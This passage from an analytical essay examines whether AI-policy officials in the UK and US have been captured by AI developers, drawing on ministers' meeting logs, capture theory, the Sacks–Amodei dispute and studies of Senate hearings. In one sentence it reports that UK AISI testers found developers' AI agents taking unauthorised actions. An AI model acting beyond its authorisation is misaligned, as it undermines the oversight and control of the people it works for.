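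The administration's later conduct is also evidence against the idea that it identified with developers as a group. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, left the top job at CAISI after less than a week. According to Washington Post sources cited in the Ukrainian news report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), the administration pushed him out because of his connection to Anthropic, which it was fighting with at the time. His successor, Chris Fall, came from government science and stayed for about three months.

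Sacks left in March 2026. Krishnan announced that he would leave at the end of June to start an outside institution for AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). By September, executives and officials were competing to become the next AI czar, and *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) described the president's wish for a force to take on people who fear AI catastrophe. In October, Trump gave the AI czar job to the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer who had once run the Securities and Exchange Commission (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Clayton leads the new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

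"Doomers" names an out-group, and a common opponent can bring people together. But that group includes people who work at AI developers as well as outside critics, so the label splits the industry, with optimistic investors and some companies on one side and safety-minded researchers on the other. This division also follows party politics fairly closely, so what Wei's interviewees said about party loyalty still describes the White House better than identification with the AI industry does.

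### Company staff on government programmes

Two American programmes have brought company staff closer to government. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They included OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, announced the US Tech Force, which planned to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for up to two years. Partner companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, could lend managers to the programme and agreed to consider its graduates for jobs.

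Such programmes give officials opportunities to identify with the industry, but they are not evidence that officials have done so. Executives who join the army could also come to identify with soldiers. Detachment 201 advises the army on technology and does not regulate AI developers, and most Tech Force recruits were supposed to build software.

If the Australian result applies here, Tech Force deserves more attention than Detachment 201. Its recruits are mostly early in their careers and know which companies might hire them afterwards. They would matter for AI policy only if agencies had them help write it or test the developers' models.

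### A mission older than the institutes

Officials in the testing institutes may share a sense of mission with people at the developers. Several of the institutes' senior scientists have also worked at developers. In 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei wrote a paper proposing that people could supervise very capable AI systems by having the systems debate each other. Irving became UK AISI's chief scientist, Christiano became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor, and Amodei co-founded Anthropic and runs it.

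These officials did not necessarily take their outlook from the industry, because the fear that advanced AI could escape human control is older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines more intelligent than people in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI's founding. The belief led people like Christiano to their jobs in the industry. He was writing about how to control advanced AI as a doctoral student, before he joined OpenAI.

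The same belief can lead one person to work for a developer and another to join a government institute. The two would agree on much without either having influenced the other. An environmental regulator may similarly agree with a conservation charity because both attract people who care about rivers. The shared belief also does not always favour the companies. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, publicly called for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" two months before he became the first chair of the body that grew into UK AISI.

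A shared mission could still distort judgement. An official might trust a developer that talks a lot about safety more than one that doesn't, even when the evidence for their claims is equally good. This would favour some companies and might not help the rest of the industry. UK AISI's record gives some reason to doubt that this happens, since its testers reported unauthorised actions by Anthropic's agents as well as OpenAI's.

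The protective effect of professional identity in the Dutch study may also be weaker here. Veltrop and de Haan explained the effect by describing supervisors and the financial sector as rival groups, so that strong attachment to one interferes with loyalty to the other. Bank supervisors work only for the government, whereas AI safety researchers work for governments, universities and developers, go to the same conferences and may see themselves as one profession. Pride in that profession would not necessarily make a tester more independent of developers, though pride in being a public official or an independent examiner seems more likely to do so.

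### A survey that could settle it

A useful survey would adapt the Dutch questions and ask them separately about each developer, the AI safety community, the official's profession and their employer. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a high score meant attachment to a cause or to one company. The survey should include policy officials and legislators' staff as well as testers, and ask whether they hope to work for a developer.

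Researchers would need to ask recruits these questions before their first day and every year afterward, even if they leave. If recruits with no industry background already score as high as their experienced colleagues, contact at work is probably not the cause. If individuals' scores rise as they spend more time with developers, but do not rise among similar officials who have little contact with them, contact is the better explanation. Following those who leave would show whether average scores rose only because tougher officials left.

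The survey should also test judgement directly. Each official could read several technical claims about a model's safety, some of which the researchers know to be false. The researchers would attribute each claim at random to a developer, a university or an independent tester, and ask how much further checking it needed. Because the wording would be identical, any difference in trust would come from the named source. Some extra trust in developers might be sensible, because they know more about their own models. It would be much harder to excuse officials for accepting more false claims when they are attributed to developers, especially if the officials who identify most with developers do so most often.

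Researchers would need roughly 240 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.18, about the size of the Dutch effects. CAISI alone probably could not supply that many, so the survey would have to cover several institutions in both countries. Officials would also have to trust that their employer could not identify their answers. The Dutch researchers guaranteed this with complete anonymity, but that prevented them from linking anyone's answers to an outside assessment of that person's work. An independent university could hold the key that connects the two, though officials who test models for national security risks might still decline to take part.

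## Prestige and personal contact

An official who feels no kinship with AI companies may still be impressed by the people who run them, or come to like the representatives who visit every month. Kwak treats status and relationships as separate from identity, though the three often occur together. He imagines an agency employee meeting a bank's lawyer. The two may have gone to the same law school, the lawyer may earn several times as much, and their children may go to the same school. Any one of these facts alone could make the lawyer more persuasive.

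### Deference to high status

The economists Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave participants a trivia quiz and then named some of them "stars". The participants believed the stars had earned the title in the quiz, but the choice was effectively random. The participants then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Kwak reports that players offered more to stars. In related experiments, high-status players did better in a market even when everyone could see that their status was random.

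The stars experiment shows that people treat high-status players generously, but it doesn't show that they believe what those players say. Some participants may also have expected a good quizzer to reject a low offer. Other experiments come closer to testing belief. In a repeated game, participants responded more often to a signal from a high-status player than to one from a low-status player. In a fund-raising experiment, low-status participants tended to copy high-status ones who gave first, while high-status participants were less likely to copy low-status ones. Kwak also cites a society in which people listen more to great turtle hunters than to others, though skill at hunting turtles is no guide to skill in public affairs. He adds that status matters most on subjects that people find hard to learn about on their own.

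An official can defer in this way without wanting anything from the speaker. Kwak suggests that people also adopt the opinions of those they admire because it makes them feel a little more like them. The internal risk models that bank regulators accepted in the 1990s had this kind of appeal. The old capital rule treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. Famous economists supported the models, though nobody had tested them much in practice. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics had a sensible reason to trust the economists, and could also take a little pleasure in being up to date. Both motives favoured the models, so nobody could tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

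### The effect of familiar people

Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti found that a supermarket cashier's speed depended on how productive the cashiers immediately behind her were, who could watch her work. The effect disappeared if their shifts rarely overlapped with hers. Kwak infers that people care what others think of them, especially others who can see what they do and whom they will meet again.

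Mas and Moretti measured effort, not leniency, and their result does not imply that contact always makes people more lenient. An examiner watched by strict colleagues might become stricter. The effect on an official depends largely on who is watching. If company staff notice every decision and come back next month, while the public hardly notices, the official will feel the company's disappointment more than the public's.

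The finance blogger Steve Randy Waldman described the effect after US Treasury officials invited him to a briefing in November 2009. He left more sympathetic to them and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". Kwak attended a similar briefing a few months later and notes that the only material benefit guests received was cookies. A company could win over an official in the same way that these officials were winning over a critic.

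The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite offered an even simpler explanation, that regulators cooperate with firms because they want to avoid conflict at work. This could affect even an official who would never take a job in the industry. It is uncomfortable to repeatedly refuse someone who is pleasant and well prepared.

Consumer groups could in principle build the same relationships, but Kwak argues that they seldom have the staff to meet officials regularly. In 2009 and 2010 Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of hundreds of organisations, campaigned in Congress for tighter financial rules. When agencies began writing the detailed regulations after the law passed, companies could send far more people than the coalition could. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, said that it had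 held 475 meetings in five months. He estimated that "90-plus percent" were probably with larger institutions or corporations.

Gensler, however, is a good counterexample. He had been a partner at Goldman Sachs, so background, status and contact all gave him reasons to sympathise with the banks, but he pushed for strict derivatives rules that much of the industry opposed. The 475 meetings are good evidence of unequal access, but they do not show that access made the regulator more lenient.

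### Deference at the New York Fed

The best evidence from inside a regulator comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed staff and found that many were afraid to contradict their superiors. Some also thought supervisors had deferred too much to banks and followed up problems too gently. One reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

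That remark fits the idea that contact changes people quickly. But it is one employee's impression of colleagues, collected after a disaster, when people were looking for explanations. Much of what Beim described was deference to bosses, which could make bank supervisors timid even if they did not feel warmly towards bankers.

The New York Fed then hired more specialist examiners. One of them, the lawyer Carmen Segarra, joined in October 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in September 2014. In one case, the Fed's team discussed a deal in which Goldman would help the Spanish bank Santander look better capitalised. Before meeting Goldman, the senior supervisor on the team called the deal "legal but shady" and talked of firing a shot across Goldman's bows. The team was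 much milder in the meeting. Afterwards, a colleague said they did not want to discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future.

The recording shows that officials who were privately critical went easy on the bank in person, as the relationship theory predicts. But the colleague attributed this to the need for information. A supervisor who depends on a bank to volunteer facts has a reason to stay on good terms with it, as in McCarty's model, even if the two sides dislike each other. The officials also had not adopted the bank's view of the deal, so this was not cognitive capture.

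Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. She sued, claiming it had punished her for refusing to change her findings. A judge dismissed the case in 2014, ruling that the guidance she relied on was not a law or regulation, so the court never decided whether the supervision had been too soft.

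The New York Fed replied that it "categorically" rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision, and that it based personnel decisions only on job performance. At a Senate hearing that November, Dudley said a supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat. This is a reasonable defence, since a supervisor's main job is to keep banks safe, and catching wrongdoers is only part of that job. The approach he described is also close to the cooperative style that Adair Turner worried about.

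### Engineers, executives and a prime minister

In early 2024, an expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described how company executives who opposed AI regulation appealed to status, dismissing experts outside the industry as old and out of date and promoting "the builders" as people who understood the technology and therefore did not fear it. But some of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who built it. Another interviewee, at a think tank in the European Union, thought that politicians sought closeness to "the cool tech CEO". A third said that one executive's many friendships and personal charm helped explain that executive's large voice in policy debates. These are three people's impressions, and none of them identified a decision that prestige had changed.

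The most famous British example is Rishi Sunak's conversation with Elon Musk in London on 2 November 2023, just after the AI summit at Bletchley Park. The prime minister asked most of the questions, a reversal of the usual roles of a head of government and a guest. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and recently started another AI company, xAI, so he knew something about the subject. But Sunak also asked him about the future of work, and Musk predicted that eventually nobody would need a job. Running car and rocket companies had not made Musk an authority on labour markets, so asking him about work looks more like deference to status than to expertise.

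An effect on policy is much harder to find. A week before the interview, Sunak had already announced the AI Safety Institute and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Musk told him that regulation would be annoying but that having a referee was a good thing. Even if Sunak was star-struck, Musk was recommending more oversight than many developers wanted.

The closest American parallel is President Trump's dinner for technology executives on 4 September 2025. The guests, who included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and the heads of Google and Microsoft, took turns thanking the president and describing their investments. Zuckerberg gave a figure of at least $600 billion, and a microphone later caught him telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted. At this dinner, it was mostly the executives who deferred to the president. Prestige does not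 necessarily favour the industry when an official has more prestige and power than the executives he meets.

### What British ministers' diaries record

British ministers have to publish their meetings with outside organisations, so the UK has much better data on such meetings than the United States. Most counts concern Peter Kyle, who was technology secretary from July 2024 to September 2025. *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms* (Stacey and Milmo, 2025) compares his meetings with those of his Conservative predecessor, Michelle Donelan. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) counts only meetings with Google, Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* gives a broader figure that includes meetings held by senior civil servants across the government.

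Two other counts, in Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025) and *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), come from official answers to questions in Parliament. The longest series is in Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026), which covers ministers in London and Edinburgh and members of the Scottish Parliament.

| Period | Meetings counted | Number | Source |
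|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | Ministers and senior civil servants with the technology industry | 161 | City AM |
| Six months under Labour | Kyle with people from or close to the industry | 28, nearly 70% more often than Donelan | Stacey and Milmo |
| January–March 2025 | Kyle with seven large US companies | 15 | Tech.eu |
| January–June 2025 | Ministers with OpenAI | 6 | Parallel Parliament |
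| July 2024–February 2025 | Technology department officials with creative industries, and with AI companies | 52 and about 39 | Parallel Parliament |
| 2022 and 2025 | AI-related meetings with any organisation | 42 and almost 500 | Transparency International UK |

The eleven-fold rise in the last row is less dramatic than it looks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the series starts in a year when few ministers had much reason to discuss AI. The series also includes unions, charities and companies that only use AI. The content of the meetings is more informative. Of 103 AI-related meetings with Scottish ministers and legislators since 2022, 63% involved arguments for more AI or more infrastructure for it, and 9% dealt with risks.

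The comparison with creative industries, however, suggests that officials did not simply come to agree with whoever they met most. Publishers and musicians were arguing with AI companies over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work. From July to November 2024, the department's officials met the creative industries 31 times and AI companies about 14 times, excluding meetings that both attended. In December the government still proposed, as its preferred option, the kind of copyright exception that AI companies wanted.

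Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) found that businesses and their trade associations accounted for 84% of ministers' meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Ministers met no environmental groups and only two community groups, both after choosing those groups' areas for development. Access to ministers is also unequal outside technology. The same organisation's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) found that two banks, HSBC and Barclays, together met Treasury ministers more often than every charity, consumer body and campaign group put together.

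Individual entries also show ministers meeting many organisations other than frontier developers. The technology department's published meetings (DSIT, 2026) include about 80 entries for Narayan, the AI minister, between October and December 2025. Only five name one of Tech.eu's seven companies as the sole guest, and a sixth entry is missing the organisation's name. Fourteen concern AI infrastructure, mostly with chip makers, data-centre firms and investors. Narayan met OpenAI once, about regulation and infrastructure. He also met the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks, and discussed AI safety with Stanford University. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had three meetings listed as about AI and copyright, with Universal Music, Sony Music and Elton John.

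All these figures miss some contact. Ministers do not have to report WhatsApp messages or impromptu calls, and special advisers do not have to declare meetings with lobbyists. Transparency International UK cites a Guardian report that the prime minister's main business adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with major US technology companies. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, also refused to give details of its own meetings, according to *Disclosing meetings with US tech companies could harm UK-US ties, Ofcom says* (Figueiredo, 2026). The gap is serious because private messages between people who know each other are the kind of contact that Kwak's theory is about.

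### The thinner American record

The United States has no comparable list for 2025 or 2026. The Trump administration ended the Biden administration's practice of publishing White House visitor logs. Lobbyists must file quarterly reports that list their clients, the issues and the agencies or chambers of Congress they contacted, but not the individual officials or the dates. A researcher can learn that OpenAI lobbied the Commerce Department in a given quarter, but not how many meetings it held.

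Wei and colleagues cite older research which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. That share is close to Gensler's estimate for derivatives, but it doesn't measure industry's share of conversations with officials. Many of the lobbyists who listed AI among their issues may have spent little time on it.

### Did contact cause the agreement?

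Meetings may follow from a policy that a government has already chosen, as when a government that wants data centres meets the people who build them. In February 2025 Kyle met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. DSIT recorded the purpose as discussing the "upcoming" memorandum between the company and the government, so the decision to cooperate came before the meeting, though earlier contact may have led to it. Anthropic had itself asked to see Kyle and the prime minister, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025). In one of their meetings it was Kyle who informed the company, explaining why the government was renaming the AI Safety Institute.

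Officials also meet developers to learn from them. Kyle defended his meetings with technology companies by saying that they are how a government delivers "value for the public". Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, based on released documents, reports that he asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to "sense check" AI policy. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 and is one of the people best qualified to judge a claim about AI, but the policy would affect his company. The request went beyond gathering facts and is better evidence of trust than meetings alone. Trust in a real expert is not necessarily excessive, though it would be a problem if Kyle did not also ask equally qualified people without a commercial interest.

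Some meetings mean even less. One of Wei's interviewees said elected officials more or less have to see lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub.

A group of unnamed senior technology workers in Britain offered a more suspicious interpretation in November 2026. In Inside Track x Big Tech's *Where is the Law?* (2026), they wrote that their industry believes governments should exist to support it, and that many politicians may have "come to internalise this as well". Having worked on the companies' influence campaigns, they are well placed to describe what the companies were attempting. They are a weaker source on what politicians believe, and they make that part of the claim tentatively.

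Researchers could use ministers' public statements instead of a yearly survey to compare views over time. They could score how closely each minister's speeches and answers matched developers' positions before and after contact increased. DSIT has released meeting data for April 2023 to March 2026, which covers governments of both main parties. If a minister who often met developers moved three points towards them on a ten-point scale, and a similar minister who rarely met them moved two, contact could account for only one point. The other two would probably come from something that affected both ministers, such as an election or better AI models.

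The change of technology secretary from Kyle to Kendall in September 2025 allows a rough comparison between officials. In her first full quarter, Kendall's diary listed five separate entries with one of Tech.eu's seven companies, two roundtables that included some of them, and two entries with no name. Kyle had 15 meetings in the first quarter of 2025. Her diary was therefore less crowded, though Kyle's quarter included a trip to San Francisco and an international AI summit. If personal contact mattered a great deal, policy should have become less favourable to developers under Kendall, other things being equal. The comparison is limited, however, because she served the same prime minister and inherited Kyle's commitments.

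A better test would use contact that changed for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinions. In July 2026 the government broke up the technology department, and Narayan moved to a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department (Howse and Figueiredo, 2026, *UK's AI strategy gains prominence with minister now at center of government*). He kept the AI brief, but civil servants in two departments now manage his diary. If his visitors changed and his views then changed too, contact would be a plausible cause. But the move also brought new colleagues and a new emphasis on growth, which could change his views as well.

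Ministers also have to defend government policy in public whatever they think of it. Backbench MPs and members of Congress are freer to disagree, so they would be better subjects if researchers could obtain their diaries. For ministers, the useful evidence would be private advice, or what they say after leaving office. What Sunak now says about AI is awkward evidence because he became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. He said he would give the pay to charity, but he still has ties to both developers.

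The subjects of meetings could help show whether evidence or goodwill towards a company changed an official's mind. Suppose a company talks to an official only about electricity supplies for data centres. If the official then changes their mind about electricity, the company may have supplied good evidence. If the official also becomes more relaxed about testing models for dangerous capabilities, which nobody discussed, goodwill is a better explanation than evidence. The published purposes of meetings are often too vague for this comparison, since Narayan's entries repeatedly say only "To discuss the UK's AI ecosystem". Researchers would need the minutes, which officials do not always take.

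## Which industry views officials are said to have absorbed

Critics have given two nearly opposite accounts of which industry views officials absorbed. In 2023, many said that officials had taken on a preoccupation with extreme future risks, such as AI escaping human control, from developers and the donors close to them. Later critics said that officials had come to believe that regulation stifles innovation and that the United States must beat China. Under the first account, captured officials regulate the wrong things or write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, while under the second they hardly regulate at all. Anyone scoring a minister's speeches against the developers' position therefore has to specify that position first.

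### Extreme risk as the industry's subject

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. When Rishi Sunak held a summit on frontier AI safety, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, protested in an open letter. They said the event focused on remote risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules, and sidelined the people AI already affected.

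This charge could be true even if nobody lied. If officials see the problem as what future models might do, the obvious remedy is to test those models, and the obvious experts are the people who build them. Officials then have less time for other questions, such as whether a welfare agency should use an algorithm to detect fraud.

*AI Safety* (2024), by Deepak P, looks for this effect in the EU's AI Act. In the first draft, from April 2021, most mentions of safety were about people's safety and appeared alongside health and fundamental rights. By December 2023, Deepak P argues, the wording had moved towards the safety of the AI itself. But ChatGPT had come out in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had barely considered. The final Act also kept its strict requirements for AI used in hiring and welfare, so the new concern did not simply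 replace the old one.

Defenders of the focus on extreme risk can point out that the fear is older than the AI companies and that campaigners with no product to sell have also spread it. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade over 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures.

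The same essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts the public. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a minister with time for only one bill has to choose which risks to address.

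Developers also resisted binding rules on the risks they had described. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that the US government had accepted an approach to regulation led by industry expertise. But much of the industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that proposed documentation and review requirements for the largest companies' most advanced models. Talk of extreme risk may therefore have suited developers only while the response was voluntary. Critics who hold this view still have to explain why developers would issue warnings that invited a bill they then had to defeat.

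### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how two groups, without needing to meet, both supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason for them. Bootleggers supported them because they made money when their legal competitors had to close for the day.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the largest developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere, but says they meet lawmakers repeatedly and make some descriptions of the problem seem legitimate and others marginal. Officials could therefore absorb a view that suits large developers from people who have no financial tie to those companies and whom officials have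 little reason to distrust.

Competition can give AI companies a reason to support rules that would hurt their rivals more than themselves. According to the R Street Institute, the technical lead in generative AI has alternated among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. In a hypothetical case, a safety rule that costs every developer $5 million a year would take 10% of revenue from a company with $50 million in annual sales, but only 0.1% from one with $5 billion.

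Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) also urges caution, because safety regulation has wide support among researchers, politicians and the public, and powerful organisations could use it to enrich themselves unjustly. This definition of capture fits a company that profits from a rule better than one that profits from having no rule, so it suits the first charge more than the second.

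The R Street Institute prefers private governance, such as standards bodies and insurers, and mentions credit-rating agencies as a model. That example is awkward because, before 2008, the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Private overseers can also come to share their clients' views.

A bigger problem for the theory is that few companies have acted as bootleggers, backing regulation for their own gain. In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the law. If safety rules reliably held back smaller rivals, more of the leading companies should have wanted this one.

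### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's answer

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made the bootlegger charge against Anthropic. On 14 October 2025, he replied on X to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company. According to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Sriram Krishnan, Sacks's colleague, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to make AI law for the whole country.

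Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, made three main points:

- SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.
- Tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense.
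- Anthropic would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

The exemption is the best of these answers. In the invented example, a company with $50 million in revenue would now pay nothing, while one that had grown to $600 million would pay about 0.8% of its revenue. The cost would fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest competitors. SB 53 still requires smaller companies that train frontier-scale models to report critical safety incidents, so the exemption is not quite complete. It also covers only one law, and Sacks was complaining about state regulation in general.

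Anthropic clearly had the accusation in mind before Sacks made it. When the company endorsed SB 53, Amodei said it did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. He also said he had had mixed feelings about the earlier bill. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, so he did not need Anthropic to persuade him that frontier AI called for a law.

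Sacks described only an attempt at capture. To meet Carpenter and Moss's definition, he would also have had to show that Anthropic's efforts had turned policy away from the public interest.

Sacks and Amodei were still arguing in August 2026, after Sacks had left the White House. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks compared any AI regulator to the offices that issue American driving licences and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Amodei said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn sided with Amodei on this point. He argued that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that the public is better off with those rules even though big chains probably find them easier to follow. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, such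 rules would show weak capture at most.

### Innovation and the race with China

The second charge is that companies, which benefit from light regulation whichever country leads in AI, have presented this commercial preference as a national need, so that officials can adopt it without feeling that they are doing anyone a favour. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". Policymakers fear that a rival country will dominate AI, so they remove any safeguard that might slow their own developers and expect this to make them more secure. Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems but thinks they call for stronger regulation.

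Sacks argued the other side at a conference in October 2025. He said China was the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States in AI, and that different rules in every state would slow American companies down and could lose them the race. An official could believe all this without a developer's influence, since rivalry with China dominates much of American foreign policy. Concern about China has also cost the industry money. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, a restriction Nvidia had no commercial reason to want.

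Some of the argument is easy to check. Sacks said China would not adopt the same constraints, but Kahn points out that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. If an official keeps repeating the general claim after learning this, that is some evidence of a fixed belief, though the belief could as easily come from party ideology as from a company.

American officials have not held the second view consistently either. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Less than a year later, his department was preparing to review new models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

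### One hundred news articles

The largest attempt to catalogue industry influence over AI rules mostly supports the second charge. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "government adopting industry framing", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

The researchers drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a collection they had built through their own reading, and used these to check the list. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people labelled each article independently, then settled their differences by discussion. Before that discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for the remaining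 35.

About half of the articles, 49, also contained an argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture. The most common, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Appeals to the national interest, including talk of an AI race, ranked third, and appeals to competitiveness ranked fourth, with 12.

The label closest to cognitive capture, "government adopting industry framing", appeared with the competitiveness argument in eight articles. This shows that officials and companies used similar language, but applying the label means assuming that the language started with industry, which a news report can seldom establish.

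Birhane and colleagues say that they do not try to measure how far capture occurs, and that their results cannot show whether any mechanism changed a rule. Yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, a much stronger claim than a count of press reports can support. Some of the 249 instances would not be capture under a stricter definition. For example, "Disregard existing laws" covers companies accused of breaking copyright or privacy law, but a company can break the law without influencing the officials who enforce it.

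Press reports also depend on what journalists notice and choose to cover. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. The first group were chosen because they concerned capture, so the count depends heavily on which articles are included. Friendships and private conversations rarely make the news. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may be biased and that industry may also influence the press.

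None of the 11 recurring arguments they found is a warning about extreme risk, even though one of the periods included the Bletchley summit. This does not refute the first charge, because the researchers were recording arguments that justified weaker oversight. If they had looked for arguments in favour of licensing, they might have found a different pattern in the same articles.

### Six Senate hearings

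Transcripts are better than news reports for tracing who said what first. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Leach identified three assumptions that witnesses and senators shared:

- AI will bring tremendous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
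- American companies are building it in line with American values, in competition with China.

Leach argues that industry witnesses introduced these assumptions and senators took them up. The best evidence concerns the first assumption. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems could not do so. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Senator Dick Durbin mentioned AI turning a napkin sketch of a website into working code, which closely resembles a demonstration OpenAI had given two months earlier.

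The order of Leach's own examples is weaker evidence that senators absorbed the other two assumptions from industry. Bill Dally of Nvidia said at the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. Senator Chris Coons also raised the spread of Chinese values at the first hearing, months before the industry witnesses whom Leach quotes on China testified. The transcripts don't show whether the senators picked up these ideas from companies in private, got them from newspapers, or already held them.

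Industry also dominated the witness list less than Leach suggests. The paper counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but its appendix lists 21 witnesses, with eight classed purely as technology industry and three more as partly so. Some of the other witnesses shared the industry's assumptions. For example, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had called for a pause in AI development, estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

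Senators who adopted the industry's language still proposed strict rules. Leach cites Blumenthal's remark that a pause in development was not going to happen as a sign that he thought AI inevitable. But Blumenthal went on to compare the industry to a gold rush without enough law enforcers, and in September 2023 he and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body should license advanced models, which counts against the second charge. A supporter of the first charge would reply that Altman had asked the same subcommittee for licensing in May. Critics can therefore use Blumenthal as an example of either kind of capture, depending on which of his statements they pick.

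### Safety work that keeps regulators away

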